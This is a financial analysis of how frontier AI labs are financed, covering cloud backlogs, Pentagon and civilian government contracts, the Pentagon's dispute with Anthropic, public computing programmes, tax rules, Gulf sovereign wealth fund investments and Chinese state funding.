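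The labs matter more to future sales. A company's backlog is the value of what customers have contracted to buy but have not yet received. The backlogs of AWS, Microsoft's commercial business and Alphabet are $578 billion, $677 billion and $567.7 billion, $1.82 trillion in total. Anthropic's commitments to these three companies come to at least $350 billion, or 19% of the combined backlog, after subtracting roughly $40 billion for SpaceX from a total that covers all four companies. Its $121.3 billion commitment to Google equals 21% of Alphabet's backlog.

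OpenAI's part is harder to estimate because its $750 billion of compute deals includes some with Oracle and other suppliers. If half of that amount were in the three companies' backlogs, the two labs would account for about 40% of the total. The share would be 19% if none of it were, and 60% if all of it were. Even at the middle estimate, the cloud companies are borrowing and building partly in the expectation of payments from two customers, one of which spends more than twice what it earns.

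The cloud companies would not necessarily lose all of this business if one lab failed. They could rent the chips to someone else, and Microsoft and Amazon both say that demand still exceeds what they can supply. Amazon also sells access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and others through its Bedrock service, so a business could switch from one lab's model to another without leaving Amazon. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two to three years. Being able to rent out the chips again and offer other models protects Amazon well against the failure of one lab. It protects Amazon much less against a general fall in demand for AI, when the company would need new customers for many chips at once.

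### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, owns xAI, which develops the Grok models. Like Google DeepMind, xAI can draw on money from its parent's other businesses. It can also draw on the money from SpaceX's June listing. SpaceX also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, a competing lab, for $1.25 billion a month.

SpaceX received $3.75 billion from Anthropic in the third quarter, at the full rate. The contract has a 90-day notice period, so this may make up most of Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term compute that quarter. The rent helps SpaceX pay for its data centres, so part of the money available to xAI depends on how well Claude sells. However, xAI can't train Grok on chips that Anthropic is using.

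Meta has also considered selling spare computing capacity. When reports of the plan appeared in July, FactSet took them as a sign that Meta's own AI work was not using all the capacity it was building. FactSet also questioned how easily a company could take leased capacity back if its own needs grew, and whether leases with short exit clauses would last. SpaceX's three-month notice period makes it easier to take capacity back, but it also makes it easier for the tenant to leave. If Anthropic gave notice because its sales were falling, SpaceX would have three months to find another tenant, probably in a weaker market, or start paying for the chips itself.

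## How much do the United States and its allies spend on frontier AI?

Governments support frontier AI in three main ways. They buy access to models, build public computing centres, and give subsidies and tax relief to companies that make chips or equip data centres. Only the purchases are revenue for the labs. State-owned investment funds, mostly from the Gulf and Asia, put in larger sums, but as shareholders.

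### What the Pentagon buys

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO 2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is the most the government can spend under an agreement. An obligation is the amount it has legally committed to spend, and payment comes later. If an agency orders $2 million of work under an agreement with a $200 million ceiling, the company can count on only $2 million unless the agency orders more.

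HigherGov, a database of government contracts, shows that the Pentagon initially obligated $1,999,998 to OpenAI, or 1% of the agreement's ceiling. By the end of March 2026, the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year and raised its potential value by one dollar. HigherGov's record for Anthropic, which dates from August 2025, shows the same initial obligation. Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out that the four companies would receive the full $800 million only if the Pentagon exercised every option.

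The public records probably understate what the labs have earned. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents its reporters obtained through a lawsuit. Later versions of the agreements added work that the government redacted. An amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated February 27, 2026, provides for company engineers to work inside military commands. The HigherGov record, last changed a month later, shows no extra money for this work. The Pentagon may be paying under a separate agreement, or the payment may be missing from public data.

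OpenAI also has a $3.5 million contract to train staff at US Cyber Command, according to Poulson. That is 75% more than the Pentagon had obligated under the "$200 million" agreement.

Besides money, these agreements allow the labs to receive test datasets for military uses, briefings on operations and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, according to The Intercept's documents. In return, the labs brief officials on what their next models will be able to do. A lab might accept a $2 million agreement for that access, or because a successful prototype can lead to a much larger production contract without a new competition.

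Larger purchases may have begun in 2026. On May 1 the Pentagon announced deals with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the startup Reflection AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). The companies' products will be available through GenAI.mil, an internal portal that more than 1.3 million defence staff have used. If the Pentagon paid one lab $20 a month for each of those users, the lab would earn about $312 million a year. That is less than 1% of OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue, and such a large buyer would probably pay less.

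### Federal AI budgets and civilian agencies

The labs' contracts make up a small share of federal AI spending. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) examined 1,743 federal contracts dated between September 2023 and March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. The contracts had a potential value of $91.8 billion, of which the government had obligated $7.2 billion, or 8%. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of the potential value.

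The obligations average about $2.8 billion a year over the two and a half years. This is only a rough measure of AI spending, because the search misses contracts that don't mention AI and counts the full value of those that mention it only in passing. Denford and colleagues found that large, established vendors now dominate the market. Some of their revenue reaches the labs, since contractors such as Palantir build the labs' models into products for the military.

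The Pentagon's budget lines are similarly broad. Its request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI, but about $9.4 billion of that was for drones and other unmanned aircraft. A lab would receive little of this money even if the aircraft ran on AI software.

Civilian agencies initially paid almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, arranged for each agency to get ChatGPT for $1 (GSA, 2025). A week later GSA announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government, also for $1 (GSA, 2025). At those prices the labs were losing money to win future customers. As the offers expire, GSA is renewing some agreements and has arranged discounted, usage-based pricing for ChatGPT. Revenue from civilian agencies should now grow from close to zero if their staff come to rely on the models.

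### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had been supplying the military since June 2024 and says in its statement on the dispute that it was the first frontier lab to put models on the government's classified networks. In early 2026 it was negotiating a follow-up agreement for those networks with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to sign unless the agreement prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

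In February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws and barred military contractors from doing business with it. OpenAI, Google and xAI quickly agreed to supply the classified networks. OpenAI says its agreement also rules out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons.

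The courts have split over the two designations. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported that a federal judge struck down one of them on August 27. The judge also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that models with too many restrictions could shut down during an operation.

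Anthropic can apparently sell to civilian agencies but not to the Pentagon. It has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Anthropic's court filings are the best available measure of what its government business was worth. The company's head of public sector expects an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Anthropic had expected more than $500 million of such revenue from the whole public sector in 2026. Its total revenue in the first quarter was equivalent to about $19 billion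 a year, so the Pentagon contracts were worth less than 1% of revenue and the whole public sector less than 3%.

The larger threat was to sales elsewhere. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". One financial technology customer halved a $10 million contract, negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions ran into trouble, and more than 100 business customers asked what the designation meant for them. Anthropic needed to convince a judge that it was suffering serious harm, so the high estimates deserve some caution.

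Anthropic's quarterly revenue still rose from $4.7 billion to $17.0 billion between the first and third quarters. It might have grown faster without the dispute, and the company says the designation has cost it billions. But losing the Pentagon as a customer did not threaten its ability to pay for compute. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company still warns in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and of customers who may delay purchases or demand extra protections.

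The Pentagon also depended on Anthropic. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude during the bombing of Iran in March, despite the ban. By mid-June, according to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models and would no longer rely on one provider. Moving them took about three and a half months, and the Pentagon now has several suppliers to choose from, which makes defence revenue less secure for every lab.

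### Could public computers train a frontier model?

Governments also pay for computing that researchers and companies can use. The largest American effort is the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one AI research platform. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and the department announced more than $320 million in funding for it that December. Separately, the department plans to build a machine called Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory with Nvidia and Oracle, using public and private money.

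The table shows how long each public system would need for a training run the size of GPT-4.5's, if all its chips could work together and each were as fast as an H100. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, and the middle of Epoch AI's estimates implies that training it took about 70,000 H100 chips for 127 days, or 8.9 million chip-days. Most of the chip counts and budgets are from official announcements in 2025, so some plans may have changed.

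| Programme | Chips | Public money | Time for a run like GPT-4.5's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448, in use | Up to £2bn for all public computing to 2030 | 4.5 years |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | 6,128, in use | ¥10tn for AI and chips together to 2030 | 4 years |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000, spread across providers | About $1.2bn over five years | 8 months |
| South Korea's public purchases | About 50,000, planned | ₩1.46tn for the first 13,000 | 6 months |
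| Solstice, United States | 100,000, planned | Shared with industry | 3 months |
| One EU gigafactory | About 100,000, planned | About €1bn committed for all seven | 3 months |

The British and Japanese machines are too small. India has enough chips in total, but they are of several types and in many places, and training a large model requires very fast connections between chips. South Korea plans to divide its chips between a national centre and several cloud companies. Solstice would be large enough, and its newer Blackwell chips are faster than H100s, so it could finish such a run in well under three months.

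A machine that can repeat a training run from early 2025 may still fall short of the frontier in late 2026. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, a year of Solstice's time would be worth about $2.6 billion. That is roughly enough to cover the estimated cost of OpenAI's final training runs in 2026, but not the experiments that lead up to them. A government lab would also have to take the machine away from the scientists it was built for.

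Europe's plans are the furthest from being funded. The EU opened bidding in July 2026 for seven AI gigafactories, which are large data centres for training and running models. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*, puts the programme at €30 billion but finds only about €1 billion of public money committed, equal to roughly eight days of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget.

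Even the full €30 billion, or about $35 billion, would buy slightly less than one gigawatt of data-centre capacity at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. Split equally, that would give each of the seven gigafactories about 130 megawatts. One of them could probably train a model comparable to those of 2025, but all seven together would have less computing capacity than Anthropic has already contracted for in its Broadcom-supported chip lease.

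### Subsidies, land and power

Much of the remaining public support goes to companies that supply the labs. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for chip factories in the United States, and a separate tax credit covers part of their cost. Congress raised that credit from 25% to 35% in 2025. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the chips that train frontier models, won up to $6.6 billion in grants for its factories in Arizona. This support is meant to move production to the United States, where building costs more, so it does not necessarily make chips cheaper for labs.

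In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Very little of this was new support, because $5.7 billion came from grants that Intel had already won but not yet received, and the other $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the military. Intel makes few of the chips that frontier labs train on, so the stake supports domestic manufacturing much more than frontier AI.

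The Energy Department has also offered federal land for data centres. In July 2025 it chose four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, where private developers would pay for construction. The sites' main attractions are access to power and faster permits.

Later that year it lent $1 billion to Constellation Energy to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy. Constellation must repay the loan, so the subsidy is only the interest the company saves. If the government charged two percentage points less than a private lender, the saving would start at $20 million a year.

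### What the tax deduction is worth

The 2025 tax law that boosted the hyperscalers' cash flow lets companies deduct the full cost of servers from their taxable profit in the year they start using them. Under the ordinary American tax schedule they would spread the deduction over six tax years. Suppose a profitable company buys $10 billion of servers and pays tax at 21%:

| Year | Tax saved, ordinary schedule | Tax saved, immediate deduction |
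|---|---|---|
| 1 | $420m | $2,100m |
| 2 | $672m | – |
| 3 | $403m | – |
| 4 | $242m | – |
| 5 | $242m | – |
| 6 | $121m | – |
| Total | $2,100m | $2,100m |

The company pays the same total tax either way, but it pays $1.68 billion less in the first year and $1.68 billion more over the next five, so the government has in effect given it an interest-free loan. If the company would otherwise borrow at 5%, the delay is worth about $172 million, or 1.7% of the price of the servers. About 90% of the extra first-year saving is therefore delayed tax. The gain from the 2025 law is slightly smaller than this, because the previous rules would have allowed an immediate deduction of 20% in 2026.

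Delaying tax still matters to companies whose capex is overtaking their cash flow. If $300 billion of this year's server purchases qualified, the buyers would pay about $50 billion less tax in 2026 than under the ordinary schedule, though the lasting benefit would be only about $5 billion. As long as they buy more each year, new deductions more than offset the tax due on old purchases. If they cut spending sharply, their tax bills would rise just as they were trying to save cash.

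The deduction goes to the owner of the servers, so labs that rent theirs benefit only if competition forces cloud companies to pass it on through lower rents. Google DeepMind's parent can claim it directly.

### Public money as a share of revenue and compute

For OpenAI, the shares below are based on expected 2026 revenue of $35 billion and a compute budget of $50 billion. For Anthropic, they are based on revenue of about $50 billion and compute spending of about $29 billion, the totals for the year if the fourth quarter matches the third.

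| Public payments | Amount | Share of revenue | Share of compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Pentagon prototype and Cyber Command contracts | $5.5m | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| OpenAI: if the Pentagon paid the full $200m ceiling in one year | $200m | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: public-sector revenue expected before the dispute | $500m | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Both labs: if they received all federal AI contract money | $2.8bn a year | 3.3% | 3.5% |

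OpenAI's actual share is probably between the first two rows, since the public records omit at least some of its work. The last row is far above what the labs could be receiving, because it includes all the money that goes to defence contractors and software companies. No comparable figures exist for sales to allied governments, but those sales would have to be several times larger than the American contracts to change the conclusion. Even the $500 million that Anthropic expected from the public sector would have paid for less than five days of its computing in the third quarter.

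## What do sovereign wealth funds pay for, and what do they get?

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. It buys shares and hopes to sell them for more than it paid, whereas a government that buys access to a model gets a service, and one that pays a subsidy usually wants factories or jobs. The shares carry no right to chips or computing capacity, but a state can negotiate for those in a separate agreement at the same time.

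### Who has invested, and how much

Abu Dhabi's MGX has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its founding partners were G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund with $385 billion. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and the president's brother.

MGX also invests money from outside investors. Its first fund closed with $49 billion, $4 billion above target, according to Varghese in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, reports that the money came from sovereign wealth funds in the region, pension funds around the world and other large institutions. Abu Dhabi's share is not public, but counting all $49 billion as state money would overstate the state's part.

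Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), has backed Anthropic more than once, most recently in the $65 billion round, as Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports. Of Singapore's two state investors, GIC co-led both of Anthropic's large private rounds in 2026, and Temasek joined the first. Saudi Arabia has invested mainly in xAI, through Humain, an AI company owned by its Public Investment Fund.

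For most of these deals, only the size of the whole round is public.

| Round | State-owned or state-backed investors | Whole round | What they paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | MGX | $122bn | Not public; at most about $12bn |
| OpenAI, late 2026 | UAE group including MGX | Up to $20bn | Not public; up to $10bn discussed |
| Anthropic, at $380bn | GIC, MGX, QIA, Temasek | $30bn | Not public |
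| Anthropic, at $965bn | GIC, MGX, QIA | $65bn | Not public |
| Anthropic, IPO | MGX | $81bn | Not public |
| xAI, January 2026 | Humain, MGX, QIA | $20bn | Humain $3bn; others not public |

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. If those amounts didn't change before the round reached $122 billion, all the other investors together supplied $12 billion, so MGX can't have paid more than that. MGX co-led the round, but about two dozen investors shared the $12 billion, so it probably paid much less.

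Anthropic's IPO gave a better view of one holding. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion at the first day's closing price, as Varghese reports. "Unrealized" means that MGX still holds the shares and could lose the gain if the price fell. The closing price valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion, so MGX must own at least 1.1% of the company. What it paid depends on how far its shares have risen:

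cost = gain ÷ (current value ÷ cost − 1)

MGX's stake would have cost $10 billion if it had tripled in value, or about $2.2 billion if it had risen tenfold. Either is possible because MGX bought at several prices, from before the $380 billion valuation up to the IPO. Both amounts are less than a tenth of the $141 billion Anthropic had raised by October.

### OpenAI's unfinished round

The UAE matters more to the round OpenAI is now trying to complete. In early October, MGX was discussing a syndicate of UAE funds that might invest up to $10 billion, according to Stanciuc. By the end of the month, UAE investors looked likely to be the largest backers. 信報 later reported that the UAE group had pledged billions of dollars, while SoftBank and the American investment firm Coatue were each discussing hundreds of millions.

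The round was still open in early December. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) reported that investors had wired $11 billion by November 6, without naming them. Six days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a CNBC figure of $15 billion. But Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026), citing the Financial Times on December 2, still put the total at about $11 billion. The higher figure may include pledges not yet paid. None of these reports gives the UAE's share.

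UAE funds would supply half of the round if they paid the full $10 billion and OpenAI reached its $20 billion target. Their share of OpenAI's fundraising for the year would be much smaller, because the March round brings the total to $142 billion. Even if the UAE had also supplied the entire $12 billion remainder in March, its share would be about 15%. If it had supplied a more plausible $3 billion in March, its share would be 9%.

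State-owned investors may have supplied a larger part of Anthropic's private funding, because several of them took part in both rounds. If they supplied a fifth of the $95 billion those rounds raised, that would be $19 billion, or 13% of everything Anthropic had raised by October. The fifth is an assumption, and the real share could easily be half or twice that. At xAI, Humain alone supplied 15% of the January round.

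These investments are large, but not compared with what labs spend. MGX's entire $49 billion fund would cover OpenAI's cash burn for about 13 months at this year's average rate, and MGX has already invested part of it in 14 companies. The four biggest technology companies spend $49 billion on capex in three and a half weeks.

### Chips and data centres

Gulf states can offer labs land, energy and money for data centres, but they need American permission to import the best chips. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with up to five gigawatts of capacity. G42 is building one gigawatt of the campus, called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle will operate. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. In return for access to chips, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful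 as its own.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, 35,000 would draw about 70 megawatts, which is roughly a third of Stargate UAE's first phase and 7% of the full gigawatt. American companies that operate in the Gulf can obtain separate licences, so G42's allowance does not limit the whole project. But even with enough money, the UAE needs further approvals to fill its campus.

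The promise to match capacity in the United States could cost far more than the UAE has put into OpenAI. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, matching the one gigawatt of Stargate UAE alone would cost $38 billion, and matching the full five-gigawatt campus would cost $190 billion. Lenders and partners could supply much of that. MGX and its partners, including BlackRock, Nvidia and Microsoft, have bought the American company Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expand it. Such purchases may help the UAE keep its promise, but they also make commercial sense while data-centre capacity is scarce.

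The Next Web's *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also negotiating for more computing capacity from the UAE alongside the investment in its current funding round. Dina describes the result as an option for OpenAI to lease new capacity in the region.

A state that invests in an AI company can get its money back as rent if the company leases data-centre capacity from it. Suppose UAE funds invest $5 billion in OpenAI, which then leases capacity from a state-backed UAE company for $2 billion a year. After two and a half years, OpenAI has paid $5 billion in rent. The UAE still owns its OpenAI shares and has a data centre with an American tenant, which may make it easier to get permission to import chips. The rent is not all profit, because the state-backed company has to pay for the building, servers and power.

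The UAE is also becoming an OpenAI customer. On November 2, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi covering work from government permits to Mubadala's investments (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). The state oil company, ADNOC, agreed with OpenAI and G42 to deploy OpenAI's Frontier technology (Gnana, 2026, *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI*). OpenAI can therefore receive equity investment, computing capacity and revenue from the same small group of state-backed organizations.

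### Do the funds get a say in how labs are run?

Sovereign wealth funds get little formal power. If UAE funds paid $10 billion at the current round's valuation, they would own about 0.8% of OpenAI. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors. Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose most of the company's board, and the trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Press reports on the funding rounds mention no board seat for MGX.

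An investor without votes can still influence a lab that hopes to raise money from it again. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this point in a July 2025 memo to staff that later leaked. He thought Gulf investors could supply $100 billion or more and that Anthropic needed some of it to stay at the frontier, but he worried that the prospect of further investment would give these investors soft power over the company. He proposed accepting purely financial investments and refusing other demands. He still opposed large training clusters in the Middle East on security grounds.

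This was already a softer position than Anthropic had taken in 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares. Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers for national security reasons, and a Mubadala company bought about $500 million of the shares. Anthropic's need for capital then grew much faster than the number of investors who could provide very large sums. The softer position is some evidence that Gulf investors have bargaining power, though there is no sign that they have changed how Anthropic trains or sells its models.

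### Strategic funding or ordinary investment?

The strongest evidence of a strategic motive is the UAE's relationship with OpenAI. A national security adviser chairs MGX, one of MGX's founding partners is building OpenAI's data centre, and the two sides negotiated new capacity and new shares together. UAE officials also seem to treat AI investment as part of their relationship with the United States. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) notes that a UAE delegation was seeking closer ties with American companies when Anthropic listed.

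MGX's investment in Anthropic is harder to explain this way. Amodei had ruled out the kind of data-centre deal that OpenAI accepted, yet MGX kept buying Anthropic shares, including in the IPO. Its spokesperson said that investing over several rounds had helped it keep an attractive average price. MGX also owns shares in SpaceX, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic, so it can profit from both companies. MGX seems to be betting on the whole industry. A state could build the same portfolio to secure access to whichever lab wins, but MGX's outside investors presumably want a financial return.

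OpenAI's difficult autumn is the closest thing to a test. The UAE group still pledged billions while other investors cut their commitments, when an ordinary fund might have withdrawn. But it was investing at a lower valuation than OpenAI had first wanted, and as far as public reports show, it has not filled the remaining gap. The missing $9 billion equals 2.3% of Mubadala's assets, so Abu Dhabi could probably have paid it if keeping OpenAI fully funded were a national priority. This suggests the group accepts more risk than other investors in exchange for strategic benefits, but still limits the price it will pay and the amount it will invest.

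GIC, Temasek and QIA fit the commercial reading better, because their known investments in Anthropic have no public connection to chip permits or data centres at home. Humain is closer to the UAE model. It agreed with xAI in November 2025 to build a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia, a few months before it announced its $3 billion investment in the company.

Oil income also limits what the Gulf funds can pay. A country that exports three million barrels a day, roughly as much as the UAE, loses about $11 billion a year when the price falls by $10 a barrel. That is slightly more than the largest investment in OpenAI that the UAE's funds discussed. The government can cover the loss from savings, but much of a sovereign wealth fund's wealth is in companies and buildings that it cannot sell quickly. Low oil prices constrain Saudi Arabia more than its neighbours. The International Monetary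 Fund estimated in 2025 that Saudi Arabia needed an oil price of about $90 to balance its budget, compared with about $50 for the UAE.

MGX's outside investors make it less dependent on oil, but those investors may be more sensitive to losses on AI. Singapore's funds do not rely on oil revenue. In a global recession, oil prices and AI shares could fall together. The Gulf funds would then have less to invest just as labs found it harder to raise money elsewhere.

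## How much of China's frontier AI does the state finance?

China comes closest to testing whether state support can replace customer revenue. Its leading AI developers earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic, and its government has treated AI as a strategic technology since 2017. *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026) cites an estimate that the best Chinese models are about four months behind the American frontier, down from seven at the start of the year.

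### What Chinese labs earn

Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI found that six leading Chinese firms together earned about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined (*How do Chinese AI companies make money?*, October 2026). The annualized figures as of September were roughly $11 billion and $105 billion.

| Developer | Annualized AI revenue | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4.0bn | Its own businesses, chiefly advertising |
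| Alibaba | $2.4bn | Its own businesses, chiefly e-commerce and cloud |
| Z.ai | $1.8bn | Private and city investors, then a Hong Kong listing |
| Moonshot AI | $1.0bn | Private investors |
| DeepSeek | $0.5bn to $1.0bn | Its parent hedge fund, then two funding rounds |
| MiniMax | $0.8bn | Private investors, then a Hong Kong listing |

The range for DeepSeek comes from two estimates, $1 billion from Epoch AI and $500 million from the research firm Rhodium Group, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026).

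The 10% probably understates what the larger companies earn from AI. 张 explains in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, a Chinese summary of the study, that the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of model access through their clouds. Alibaba's AI-related products brought in $1.8 billion in the second quarter, or $7.3 billion annualized. Using that figure would raise the six firms' share to about 15%, but it would also count some products that the American total leaves out.

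Wu and Ho divide the revenue into five streams. One is consumer apps, which have huge audiences but earn little. ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users. In the first nine months of 2025, about 6% of MiniMax's app users paid, and the apps' gross margin was only 4.7%. A standard plan for MiniMax's video generator cost as little as 55 yuan (about $8) a month.

Selling access to models is harder when anyone can download them. Z.ai released its GLM 5.3 Flash model on August 26, 2026, and offered it on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose which company runs a model. By September 15, another 26 companies were selling the model there, eight of them at lower prices, and Z.ai's share of the model's traffic had fallen from 88% to 22%. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

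The third stream is custom work for businesses and government bodies, and the fourth is licence fees, which are still small. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a commercial agreement, and Moonshot is reportedly seeking up to 30% of the revenue from American cloud companies. It isn't clear that copyright law protects a model's weights, so such licences may be hard to enforce.

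The last stream, indirect revenue, mostly benefits companies with other businesses. For example, ByteDance's video model makes short dramas cheaper to produce, and the producers then buy advertisements on ByteDance's Douyin app to attract viewers.

### Who pays the difference

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* projects that Chinese AI capex will double this year to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), about a sixth of the American level. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese labs' revenue covers less than 8% of that spending. By the same crude measure, OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue equals about 13% of American data-centre investment, so Chinese developers are not alone in depending on funding other than revenue.

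Most of that money comes from large technology companies. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can fund AI from advertising, games, shopping and cloud computing, much as Google and Meta do. But the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to –16 billion in the first half of 2026. The total would still have been positive without Tencent's prepayment of about 51 billion yuan for AI in the second quarter. Rhodium Group warns that weak household spending is reducing the cash these companies earn from shopping and advertising. Chinese consumers therefore help finance AI too, mostly by using these companies' other services rather than by subscribing to AI products.

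The start-ups rely on selling shares. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan privately in 2025, then 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) from private investors and listings in the first eight months of 2026, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). That is about six times their combined annualized revenue.

DeepSeek started with money from founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, and took outside investment only in 2026. The state's National AI Industry Investment Fund joined the first outside round and received about 0.28% of the company, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The round's other investors had to invest through an entity held by Liang and give up their voting rights.

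DeepSeek's second round, in October, raised 105.5 billion yuan, or nearly $16 billion. State-owned investors supplied 27% of it, compared with 2% of the first round, according to a report in The Information summarized in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (毕, 2026). These investors, which included China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, therefore contributed about 28.5 billion yuan ($4.3 billion) in the second round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that the round's investors together own 17.3% of DeepSeek, so state-owned investors hold about 5% of the company after both rounds.

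*The AI Financial Fault Line* (Cytera, 2026) argues that China's way of financing AI may weather a downturn better than America's. DeepSeek's second funding round gives this some support, because the state's share of the round rose while Chinese technology stocks were falling. But private investment also grew, from about 49 billion yuan in the first round to 77 billion in the second, so state investors weren't replacing private ones. The first-round figure is based on a total of about 50 billion yuan, which the reported shares imply.

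### Announced funds and money invested

Headline figures for Chinese state funding are much larger than the sums that reach AI labs. Government guidance funds, which invest public money in priority industries, had 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.07 trillion) of committed capital by the end of 2024. Wang points out in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that this figure counts registered capital, which the funds may not have received yet, and includes money for infrastructure. If a city registers a fund of 10 billion yuan but pays in only 3 billion, and the fund invests a tenth of that in AI companies, they receive 300 million yuan.

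| Programme | Announced size | What it pays for | Known investment in frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All guidance funds, to 2024 | 7.7tn yuan | Many industries | Total unknown |
| National chip fund, three phases | 687bn yuan | Chips and chipmaking equipment | None |
| National venture capital fund, 2025 | 100bn yuan | Chips, biotechnology, AI and others | None |
| National AI fund, 2025 | 60bn yuan | AI companies, from computing to applications | 2bn yuan in DeepSeek |
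| Shanghai computing vouchers, 2025 | 0.6bn yuan | Part of the cost of renting compute | Total unknown |

The chip fund is more than 11 times the size of the AI fund, which has put only about 3% of its announced capital into DeepSeek. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* likewise found that semiconductors get the most state support. According to 鞭牛士Bianews' account of a Rhodium Group report, state funds and related institutions supplied about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, but 47% of the investment in chips and servers, with banks, most of them state-owned, supplying another 14%.

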